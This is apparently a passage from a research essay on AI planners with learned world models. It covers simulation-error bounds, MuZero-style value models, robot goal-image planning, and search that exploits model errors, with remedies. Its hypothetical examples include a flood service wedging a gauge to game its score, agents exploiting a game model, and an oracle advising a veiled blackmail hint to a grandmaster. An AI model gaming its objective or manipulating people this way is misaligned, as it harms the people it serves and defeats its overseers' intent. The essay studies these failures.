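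The guarantee also covers only the value of the chosen plan, so a planner with an error of 0.001 may choose a plan that looks nothing like the best one, provided their values are within 0.18 of each other. Some people argue on similar grounds that if a designer writes the utility function by hand, flaws in the learned model make the planner less competent but cannot give it a different goal. The lemma supports this as long as its assumptions hold.

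### Where the guarantee fails

The lemma requires the score to be a function of variables that the model and the world share. Lobel and Parr's general version lets the model's score differ from the real one by up to r in each state, which adds r/(1 − g) to D. A small difference adds little (0.1 when r = 0.01 and g = 0.9). But suppose the service scores the gauge reading, while the town cares about its streets. If the town floods while the gauge is wedged, the two scores differ by 1, the maximum, and the lemma guarantees nothing about the streets, however small e becomes.

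Such a service can do more damage as its model improves. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the wedge will slip half of the time. Wedging the gauge then scores about 0.75. The cases in which the wedge holds contribute 0.5, and the cases in which it slips contribute about 0.25, because a working gauge would read "dry" about half of the time. Opening the gate scores 0.85, so the service opens it, and the town stays dry with probability 0.9. Once engineers correct the prediction, wedging scores 1.0, so the service switches to it, and the probability that the town stays dry drops to 0.5. Greater accuracy makes the planner better at pursuing whichever variable the binding has picked out, but it does not fix the binding, as the pointers problem showed.

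The error also has to be small for every plan that the search can reach. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* shows in a proof that the gap between a single plan's predicted and real value is a discounted sum of errors in the states that the plan actually passes through, so only those errors matter for that plan. But a planner compares many plans, and people can usually check its model only on plans that somebody has tried. Suppose the service learned from 1,000 floods in which the town either opened the gate or did nothing, and it predicts both perfectly. Nobody has ever breached the levee. If the model gives that plan a 0.95 chance of keeping the town dry and the real chance is 0.2, the service will recommend it. In this case e is 0.75, even though the model has no error on the recorded floods. A search also tends to select plans whose value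 the model overestimates.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma for this situation. This version measures the model's error only on the behavior that produced the training data, and adds a penalty that grows as the new plan differs more from that behavior. The guarantee is therefore strongest for plans that resemble old ones, where people least need a planner.

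Finally, somebody has to carry out the plan as the planner scored it, because the lemma compares a plan in the model with the same plan in the world. Some robot planners break this condition by averaging their best candidates and executing the result, which they never scored. The difference between the scored plan and the executed one can be much larger when the planner hands the plan to someone else. Suppose the town council opens the gate in only 60% of the cases in which the service recommends it, and otherwise does nothing. The town then stays dry with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If sandbags would keep it dry with probability 0.8 and the council always agrees to them, they are the better recommendation, although a planner with a perfect model of the river would rank them below the gate.

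The service could also model the council and score recommendations by what would actually happen. That would restore the guarantee, but Drexler wanted advisory systems to avoid this objective because it rewards the service for persuading people. A planner that scores plans as if people will follow them is safer partly because its scores depend less on what happens in the world.

### Models that predict only value

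A small transition error is enough for good plans, but it isn't necessary. The best-known example of planning well without one is MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind described in 2020. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched for moves in Go, chess and shogi using the true rules of each game. MuZero matched AlphaZero in those games using a learned model, and it also played Atari video games.

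He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain how it works. One network turns the current position into a latent state. A second takes a latent state and a move and computes the next latent state and a reward. A third estimates, for any latent state, how much reward is still to come and which moves are promising. During training, MuZero runs the model several steps ahead along moves from a recorded game and adjusts all three networks together so that

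- the predicted rewards match the rewards in the game,
- the predicted values match later and better estimates of the total reward, and
- the predicted move probabilities match those that the search arrived at.

MuZero's training does not require a latent state to match the board or the screen. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes MuZero's latent space as having "no direct semantic association with the environment state".

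*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) supplies the theory behind such models. It considers a set of plans and a set of value functions v, which assign a number to each state. Two models are *value equivalent* for these sets if, for every plan and every v, both give the same expected result for u + g·v(s′), the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For those plans and value functions, a planner can swap one model for the other without changing its results.

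*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a maze that has one goal. A room d steps from the goal has value gᵈ. Suppose that g = 0.9 and that the west and east rooms are both three steps away, so each is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If a door leads to the west room but the model has it leading to the east room, the model still predicts the correct value for going through it, even though this is the worst possible error by the lemma's measure (e = 1). The mistake matters when somebody asks the planner to fetch something from the east room.

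The larger the sets of plans and value functions, the fewer models are value-equivalent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that only the true model remains in the limit. A narrow task involves smaller sets, so a model for it can leave out most of the world. If engineers rewarded the flood service only for "dry" readings, a value-equivalent model would need no variable for the streets, and the service could still plan perfectly for the readings.

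*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects MuZero's training objective to this theory, but He and colleagues found that MuZero's models are only roughly value equivalent. They trained dozens of agents on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards well over short horizons and worse over longer ones, even for the agents' own way of playing. The models were least accurate for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better strategies the same agents learned later.

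He and colleagues then removed the network that suggests promising moves, so that the search could explore freely, and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. Planning still worked to some extent in one control task but failed completely in the other and in Breakout. When they restored the suggestions, the search stayed closer to familiar moves, where the model was more accurate. MuZero thus relies on restricting the search to meet the requirement that errors be small for every plan within reach.

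*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined what the latent states represent in a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The latent space separated situations that were physically close but far apart in value, and grouped situations that were a few moves apart and similar in value.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder that turns latent states back into images. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for several moves ahead and then became blurry. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished sooner, and the decoder could not show the ball in Breakout even for the current screen. The programs still played well, which Guei and colleagues attribute to the search's ability to correct errors, although very large searches made play worse. Training also rewarded accurate decoding, so an ordinary MuZero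 may well represent less visual detail than these versions. The latent state may still contain information about the ball even when the decoder fails to draw it.

The pattern persists in newer systems. *VPFlow* (2026) compares a model trained to predict value with one trained to predict latent states. The value-trained model predicted latent states much less accurately but predicted value better, and the agent still reached its goal when using it.

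Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a precise standard for a model that does describe its world. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the world is in state s, f the real transition function and f̂ the learned one. The model is *faithful* if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state and action, and if different states always have different latent states. Predicting in latent space must give the same result as acting in the world and then encoding what happened. The second condition excludes an encoder that maps everything to the same point, which would make prediction trivially easy.

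Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three well-known designs on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn from reward, could earn high rewards even though their latent predictions from camera images became inaccurate after a few steps. When translated back into physical terms, the predictions for the pole drifted from its real movement within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. They were weakest for velocities, because a single image does not show them. The researchers suggest that other parts of these agents, which estimate value or choose actions directly, may compensate for the poor predictions. The third design, LeWM, has no such parts because it learns without reward and then plans by search alone, and its predictions from images were not accurate enough to earn high reward.

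### What broad competence implies about the model

Success at one task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has an accurate model, and success at many varied tasks is much stronger. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent successful enough across many varied tasks must have learned an accurate model, whether or not its designers gave it one.

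Their theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent observes the state completely. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then take that action there", and either-or combinations of such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

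√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof extracts these estimates from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. For example, an agent might have to press a sticky switch 100 times and choose between the goals "at most k presses work" and "more than k presses work". Its first move shows which goal it chose. If each press works with probability 0.9, a competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, and its choice changes near k = 90. Anyone who asks for its choice at every k can estimate the probability from where the choice changes, without looking inside the agent.

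For P = 0.9 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.45 for two sub-goals, 0.045 for 101 and 0.014 for 1,001. Even an agent that reaches only half of the best possible success rate on sequences of 1,001 sub-goals must have a model accurate to 0.019. These are good estimates, but by the simulation lemma, a planner using a model with transition errors of 0.014 throughout could still lose up to 2.5 points out of 10 on a new objective at g = 0.9.

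The last bound is weak for rare events. If a dam bursts with probability 0.001 and an agent has a 10% failure rate, the bound is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could pass as highly competent while treating the burst as impossible. Agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of the next action need no model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if all of them are optimal.

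Requiring the agent to succeed at every goal is strict, but the method also worked with agents that did not. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The same paper, which also appeared as *General agents contain world models* (2025), states two relevant limits. The theorem shows that the agent's behavior encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An agent could therefore contain accurate information about the world while its planner computes scores from a much cruder model. The theorem also assumes full observation, so it doesn't cover the flood example, where the service cannot see the town's streets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends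 the result to agents that see only part of the state, agents that act partly at random, and less general agents, though the estimates from random agents are less accurate.

Letcher, Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that store a value for every action and goal. In the maze, a second goal one step from the east room and five from the west would give the two rooms different values, so a model that confused them would be inconsistent with the agent's stored values. In a finite world without randomness, a single goal is enough to determine the model if no two states have the same value. With randomness, the proof needs at least as many goals as states.

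In practice, far fewer goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm on four goals, all about its position. The model they extracted was also accurate about velocity, and controllers they trained inside it did almost as well as possible at reaching target velocities. Across agents, performance and the accuracy of the extracted model had a rank correlation of 0.98.

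These results make it likely that broadly capable planners will have accurate models, so a planner's objective will usually have real consequences. The results do not determine what that objective is. The theorem of Richens and colleagues takes the goals as given and holds equally for an agent directed to keep a town dry and for one directed to wedge gauges.

### Robots that plan toward a picture

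Robot planners provide a practical test because they compute their scores in learned variables, but the result can be seen on a real table. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video with no labels for tasks or success.

The robot plans as in the cup example. With z_g for the encoded photograph of the desired result, the planner minimizes

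‖P(actions; current state) − z_g‖₁,

a sum of absolute differences instead of squared ones. It replans after every action, which takes about 16 seconds. In one test, the objective was lowest for a movement of about 5 cm where the correct one was 10 cm. Such errors are tolerable as long as each step goes in roughly the right direction and the robot keeps replanning.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It always reached a target position in free space, but its success with objects varied. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, it needed two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) repeated the task with only the final photograph, and V-JEPA 2-AC failed every time. To fetch the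 object, the robot has to move its hand away from the position in the photograph, which at first makes the score worse. The paper adds a second model that predicts in larger steps and supplies intermediate goals to the first.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) instead trained much larger predictors, with up to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robots.

| Planner | Photographs supplied for pick and place | Grasping | Pick and place |
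|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, original tests | Final result and two intermediate stages | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 80% (cup), 65% (box) |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, later tests | Final result only | – | 0% (cup), 0% (box) |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with a second, coarser model | Final result only | – | 70% (cup), 60% (box) |
| Successor with 8 billion parameters | Final result only | 67% | 27% |

The setups differ too much for a precise ranking. The comparison within each study is more informative, and the one by Zholus and colleagues bears directly on the claim about accuracy. As they used more computing power for training, prediction error fell along a smooth curve. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters correctly forecast the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. Planning in simulated kitchens improved along with prediction. The models learned tasks that require only a direct movement first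 and pushing an object toward a target last. No model managed the pushing task with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations of training.

The exception was a task in which the arm has to go around an obstacle, where smaller models at first often beat larger ones. Zholus and colleagues had trained all the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own output. After they extended this to ten steps and added sharper images, larger models did better on this task too. How well planning works depends on the model's error over the whole length of the plan, as the simulation lemma implies.

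Even with a perfectly accurate model, these planners would have an observation-based objective, one that depends on the world only through what the camera will see. Their score, the predicted distance, would equal the distance the encoder would measure after the robot acted. A good enough copy of the goal photograph in front of the lens would therefore satisfy the objective. These robots have no realistic way to arrange that, but the score can differ from success at the task in more ordinary ways.

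Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, eliminated prediction error by giving a planner the simulator itself as its model. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored each candidate by how close the hand and the objects came to their target positions. It succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned model, it succeeded in 40% at the longer distance, so nearly all of those failures would have occurred with perfect predictions too. Making the learned predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which it could reliably rank actions.

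This is consistent with the simulation lemma. The planner found plans that scored well, but the score measured closeness to the target within the next five steps. The users wanted the task completed, and moving a hand into position for a grasp may not improve that score even though it helps complete the task. When Alrasheed and colleagues had a learned model predict as far ahead as the goal, success in their tests on distant goals rose from 30% to 47%. With nearby intermediate goals from an expert's demonstration, it reached 76%.

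The distance itself can also weight the wrong variables. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) found that a latent state may contain an object's exact position even though that position barely affects the distance between latent states. Suppose that each centimeter of error in the hand's position adds 1 to the distance and each centimeter of error in the cup's position adds 0.1. A plan that puts the hand in the right place but leaves the cup 20 cm from its target scores 2, while a plan that puts the cup in the right place but leaves the hand 5 cm off scores 5. The planner minimizes the distance, so it chooses the first plan and doesn't move the cup. Hu and colleagues improved planning by training the encoder so that latent distances follow distances in the variables that matter for the task.

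*Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports similar gains from representing a scene as a set of separate objects. Its planner succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm trials, compared with 35.2% for a planner that uses a newer version of the V-JEPA encoder. The older planner's score was a poor measure of the arm's real distance from its goal even when computed from images taken after the movement, so prediction errors alone could not explain the failures. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) changed the score to take the predicted path into account. On a physical arm, it reached 14 of 20 nearby goals, compared with 10 for the planner it builds on. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence because there were so few trials.

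## When the search exploits errors in the model

Model exploitation occurs when a planner selects a plan because its model wrongly predicts a good result. The flood service made this mistake when it recommended breaching the levee, a plan its model badly overrated. Such mistakes are more common than the model's average error suggests, because a search for the highest score also tends to find the largest overestimates. By contrast, a planner that wedges a gauge may be making no prediction error, because the gauge then reads "dry" just as its model predicts.

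### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares several plans that are all equally good. Each predicted score is the true value plus a random error, and the errors average zero, so no single prediction is biased. Since the true values are the same, the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favor. On average, that plan will do worse than predicted. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

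If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate for n plans is the average value of the highest of n draws from that distribution. It is 0.56σ for two plans and 0.85σ for three. For large n it grows roughly like σ√(2 ln n), slowly but without limit.

When all the plans are equally good, the curse causes only disappointment. It does harm when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose the flood service knows that opening the gate keeps the town dry with probability 0.9. It also considers n untried plans. Each would actually keep the town dry with probability 0.5, but the service's predictions of that probability have errors with a standard deviation of 0.15.

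| Untried plans | Expected overestimate of the best-scoring one | Chance that one of them outscores the gate | Town's real chance of staying dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 4% | 0.88 |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 11% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 32% | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 98% | 0.51 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but the larger search leaves the town worse off. Assuming independent errors exaggerates the effect for plans that resemble one another, because the model tends to misjudge them in the same way. But many planners improve their best candidates round by round, which can lead them toward overestimates that random sampling would seldom find.

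A clearly superior plan reduces the curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three alternatives whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54σ. With a spacing of three, the figures are 98% and 0.07σ. (The correction was needed because an error in their simulation had made the original estimates of disappointment too low.)

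*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the standard remedy, which is to treat each prediction as evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. If plans of a certain kind have an average value m and a standard deviation τ around it, the corrected estimate is

m + (predicted score − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

With m = 0.5 and τ = σ, the predicted score of an untried plan drops from 0.95 to 0.725, so the planner chooses the gate. If the prior and the error size are the same for every plan, the correction lowers expectations without changing the ranking. To change the ranking, the planner needs information about which predictions are less reliable, and records of past plans may not provide it.

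### An agent trained inside a model of a game

Engineers usually test a model by measuring its average error on recorded data held back from training. That average mostly reflects common situations, but a search selects whichever plan scores highest, however unusual it is. If a model badly overrates one plan in 1,000, checking one plan at random will find the fault 0.1% of the time. A search that compares all 1,000 plans will select the overrated one whenever the error raises its score above the rest.

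The best-known early example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a version of the shooting game Doom where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. They trained a model of the game on these recordings, then trained an agent entirely inside the model. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the game.

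In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither behavior worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent received the model's internal state as input, so it could learn to manipulate that state directly.

They made exploitation harder by adding randomness. A setting called the temperature determines how much chance enters into the model's choice of what happens next. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested it in 100 real games:

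| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play, for comparison | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the model and worse than random play in the game. The lowest setting is a poor example of an exploit because the monsters in that model never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the agent scored higher in the game than in training. Adding more randomness made the model too difficult to learn from. Scores also varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 at the best setting. Choosing the temperature by scores in the model would have selected the worst one, so finding the best one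 required tests in the real game.

### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the same effect within single searches. They compare a plan that exploits the model's errors to an adversarial example, such as an image that looks nothing like a cat but that a classifier confidently labels as one. Their main planner used the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they ran the current plan in a simulator.

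In the Wall task, the agent must go through a door to reach a target in another room. Success over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The planner solved 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. Tian and colleagues also compared pairs of candidate plans within a round. After 10 rounds, 85% of a difference in predicted cost corresponded to a difference in real cost. After 20 rounds, only 44% did, so the search was by then selecting mostly on the model's errors.

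The errors on Wall were traced to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it misjudged how far an action would move the agent, yet its error on held-out data looked normal. Retraining it on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and search method, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. This variation helps to explain why the results differ from those in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025). That paper used PointMaze, the ball-and-maze task, to compare the cross-entropy method with gradient search, which calculates how to change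 each action to improve the predicted result. The gap between predicted and real results grew steadily under gradient search and was almost absent under the cross-entropy method. Tian and colleagues also found that, on PointMaze, the cross-entropy method's final plan solved every problem that an earlier plan had solved. On Wall, with the same type of model, it failed on more than half of such problems, so robustness on one task is weak evidence of robustness on another.

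In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked gradient search on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Over 90 search steps, the average amount by which the model underestimated the remaining distance to the goal rose from 8.6 to 16.7. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 at the end.

They then tested whether the model could still tell good plans from bad ones. From each of 300 saved situations, they executed eight candidates from each of three sources and compared the model's ranking with the real one:

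| Source of the eight candidates | Rank correlation with real results | Model picks the best one (chance: 12.5%) | Average overestimate | Real error of the plan it picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of long gradient searches | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Proposals from a network trained on recorded behavior | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

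The same model ranked recorded actions fairly well, but it ranked the actions its own search selected no better than chance. Some of that drop may be because the selected actions were similar in quality and therefore harder to rank. That similarity doesn't explain the large difference in how much the model overestimated the two groups. The search was still useful, since the actions it selected came closer to the goal than the recorded ones did.

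Robot researchers see a similar contrast between judging given behavior and optimizing it. In *WoVR+* (2026), success rates predicted by a world model had a correlation of 0.97 with success rates on a real robot. The test used two control programs that had not been tuned to the model, on three tasks, with 120 trials each in the model and on the robot. Models can also misjudge given behavior. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Its training method reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. When programs learn inside a model, such false successes count as rewards. *HaWMPO* (2026) accounts for them during training, which raised average success in simulation to 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for a similar method without this step and 48.7% before any such training.

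Most published tests let the robot replan, which can hide bad plans. On Wall, the cross-entropy planner reached 88% when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan from where the first left it. The 39% figure for one long search is the more relevant warning for plans that are handed over.

### Remedies and their costs

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same purpose. If their errors are independent, averaging five of them cuts the standard deviation of the error by more than half. The planner can also penalize plans on which the models disagree. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five models, and success rose from 39% to 61%. Ensembles take more computing, and models trained on the same faulty data may agree on a mistake. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) cites a finding that disagreement among models can fall while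 their predictions move further from physical reality.

**Penalties for uncertainty.** Suppose the flood service subtracts two standard deviations of the prediction error from every score. An untried plan then loses 0.3 points, and the chance that one of 1,000 useless plans outscores the gate drops from 98% to about 0.2%. But the service would also reject an untried plan that the model correctly predicts has a 0.99 probability of keeping the town dry, because the penalty lowers its score to 0.69. Systems that train on imagined experience have the same difficulty. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a strict limit on uncertainty discards useful experience, while a loose one lets in situations the model cannot predict.

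The planner also has to recognize uncertain predictions. On Wall, predicted cost was no better than chance at separating failing plans from successful ones, and measures of how unusual the predicted states looked did little better. The search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked like ordinary success. Tian and colleagues therefore checked whether a plan's actions matched its predicted states. A small network infers from two successive predicted states the total movement the robot must have made between them. If the planned actions add up to a different movement, the plan gets a penalty. This raised success on Wall to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where they measured it. On PointMaze, where the planner had solved every problem without the penalty, success fell to 92%.

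Errors have less time to build up if the planner looks only a few steps ahead, as the simulation lemma implies. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual reward on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a related method that starts each short imagined sequence from a real recorded state.

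*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how short the horizon has to be. It calls a model exploitable if there are two plans that the model ranks one way and reality ranks the other. It proves that if the planner can vary its action probabilities continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, unless the model still ranks all plans correctly or one of the two, model or reality, gives every plan the same value. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal plans does not help. The theorem doesn't say how serious the wrong rankings are or whether a search will find them. So the paper also asks when no pair of plans can be wrongly ranked by more than ε points on both sides. If d is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured as in the simulation lemma, and each step scores between 0 and 1, this holds for effective horizons up to

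H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/d ) ].

For ε = 1, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so the model has to become 100 times as accurate for the planner to look about 10 times as far ahead. A planner with a short horizon also can't account for benefits beyond it, which is why even a perfect simulator helped little with distant targets in the tests by Alrasheed and colleagues.

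One way to reduce the model's errors is to carry out the plans that the search selects, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. The new data covers the kinds of plans the search favours, but in the flood example, collecting it would mean trying doubtful plans on a real town. The process also has to be repeated, since a retrained model may have new errors for the search to exploit. Agrawal and colleagues tested this method with gradient search in simulators. The success rate rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but stayed at 76% and 80% on two other tasks. Adversarial training worked better. They slightly altered recorded states and actions in whatever direction most increased the model's error, then trained the model on the altered data. This raised the success rate to between 92% and 98% on the three tasks, without any new trials.

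One remedy is to search less. Stopping the search early takes little computing but requires knowing when to stop, and even at its best round, the ordinary planner on Wall reached only 56% success. Liu and colleagues instead had a trained network propose plans and used the model only to compare them and make a few small improvements. On the maze task, this raised success from 68% to 89% with about a twenty-sixth of the computing. Alrasheed and colleagues report a smaller gain, from 65% to 77%, from letting a world model choose among eight actions proposed by a separate robot control program. Such a planner depends on its proposals, so it is unlikely to find a good plan that resembles nothing in the recorded behavior.

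### Goals written for a model that nobody has read

All these remedies address wrong predictions, but a search can also exploit gaps in the goal. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) argues that learned models make such gaps more likely. People who built planning models by hand usually wrote the model and the goal together, so they had to think about which changes mattered. Someone who writes a goal for a learned model may not know which variables the model contains.

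They list six ways a person can fail to rule out an unwanted side effect. The person may not realize that the side effect is possible, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. The person may misunderstand what a variable refers to, for example how small an object must be before the model classifies it as "small". The person may not know that a relevant variable exists, or the model may have no variable for the side effect. The model may wrongly predict that the side effect cannot happen, so the person sees no need to forbid it. Untrained users may also expect the system to fill in unstated limits by common sense, as another person would.

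Only the fifth case requires a wrong prediction. The second is a faulty binding, and the model may be entirely correct in the first. A model with more variables could help with these cases, but greater accuracy alone would not fix them. Klassen and colleagues describe a truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. If the model represents the oil and its effects, a planner can prefer routes that leave the animals' paths open, even though the goal mentions only the factory. The planner could also minimize the number of variables it changes, but that treats harmless changes the same as harmful ones.

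### Whether scoring plans makes exploitation inevitable

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against designing agents to find the plan an evaluator rates most highly. The evaluator might be a learned model or a prediction of what a person would approve. Some possible plans will exploit the evaluator's errors, and these may get higher ratings than any plan that doesn't, so a stronger search makes the problem worse. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing what his mother would rate as hard work. The second child has a reason to look for ways to impress her without working. The first can also misjudge a plan, but has no reason to seek out misjudgments.

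One critic replied that the agent Turner prefers also chooses plans by the output of a model. Suppose one agent scores plans by the number of diamonds its world model predicts, and another by the rating a diamond evaluator would give. Either agent can go wrong if a plan produces a falsely high number, and both depend on some component to detect this. The second agent might work just as well if the evaluator can reflect on a plan and gives a low rating to any plan that would lead to the evaluator being tricked or replaced.

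Turner answered that the two agents would not consider the same plans. An agent rewarded for high ratings would also learn to come up with plans such as studying how the evaluator works, while an agent rewarded for diamonds would learn to come up with plans about diamonds. The critic accepted that this could happen but thought the problem then became one of training, since Turner had not explained how to make an agent care about the right thing. For example, a child might learn to value difficulty instead of hard work, and enroll in ever harder courses while his grades get worse.

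The experiments support part of each position. Liu and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed and changed only the source of the plans, and the average overestimate fell from 17.4 to 1.2. This fits Turner's view that the origin of plans matters, although the improved planner still scores plans and picks the best. The check by Tian and colleagues is a simple version of the critic's proposal, because it lowers the scores of plans that don't fit their own predictions. On Wall, it reduced the share of solved problems that the final plan lost from 52% to 10%. But the search can also exploit a check that is part of the score. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%.

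Exploitation therefore seems to come from strong search against a fixed and imperfect evaluator, and a planner can score plans without searching that hard. It remains an open question whether a reflective evaluator could withstand a much stronger search. These checks are small networks that test one kind of consistency, whereas the critic had in mind an evaluator that understands what a plan would do to it.

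### Following the model where it differs from the world

On Wall, the planner rejected working plans in favor of ones its model rated higher. Where the model and the world differed, it ranked plans by the model, so its objective was about the world at most to the extent that the model was right. This alone doesn't rule out a preference about the world, since a traveler with a wrong map can end up in the wrong town while wanting to reach the right one.

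A traveler who noticed that a map contradicted itself would normally stop trusting it. The planner on Wall had already computed predicted states that contradicted its planned actions, but the contradiction did not affect its choice until Tian and colleagues added it to the score. A planner that checks doubtful predictions before acting on them behaves more like the traveler. Strengthening the search does not produce this behavior, so engineers have to build it in or train for it.

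## Planners whose model covers a game, a proof or an imagined world

A chess engine plans with a model that cannot be wrong about what its moves do. The model's states are board positions, its actions are legal moves, and the rules of chess fix which position follows each move. Some of the engine's scores are inaccurate because no engine can search most games to the end, but an inaccurate score can only lead to a worse move. If two moves produced the same position and one also upset the opponent, the engine would score them equally, because its model has no variable for the opponent's mood.

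The engine's predictions also hold on a real board if both players keep to the rules. It therefore has the accuracy that robot planners lack, but its objective is still only about the tiny part of the world that its model covers.

### Beating a grandmaster

A general system asked to beat a grandmaster may have a model that covers much more than the game. In a comment on the online essay *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a reader imagines asking an oracle, a system that only answers questions, for the plan most likely to win. There are too many possible moves for the plan to list a reply to each, so it has to consist of a first step and an instruction to come back for the next one. The oracle's model also includes its client, who might have a heart attack or become overconfident and spoil a winning position, so the search favors plans that would work despite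 such accidents. The oracle recommends asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster concludes that his opponent's side knows about his affair and will reveal it if he wins, so he loses as gracefully as he can.

Suppose that the strongest moves alone win with probability 0.90 and that the hint raises this to 0.98. A search for the highest probability of winning will choose the hint, but only if the planner can make remarks and its model predicts what they do:

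| What the model covers | What a plan can contain | Best-scoring plan |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Moves | The strongest move |
| The board | Moves and remarks | The strongest move, since no remark changes a position |
| The board and the grandmaster's playing habits | Moves | An opening that this grandmaster handles badly |
| The board and the grandmaster's private life | Moves and remarks | The hint about Madrid |

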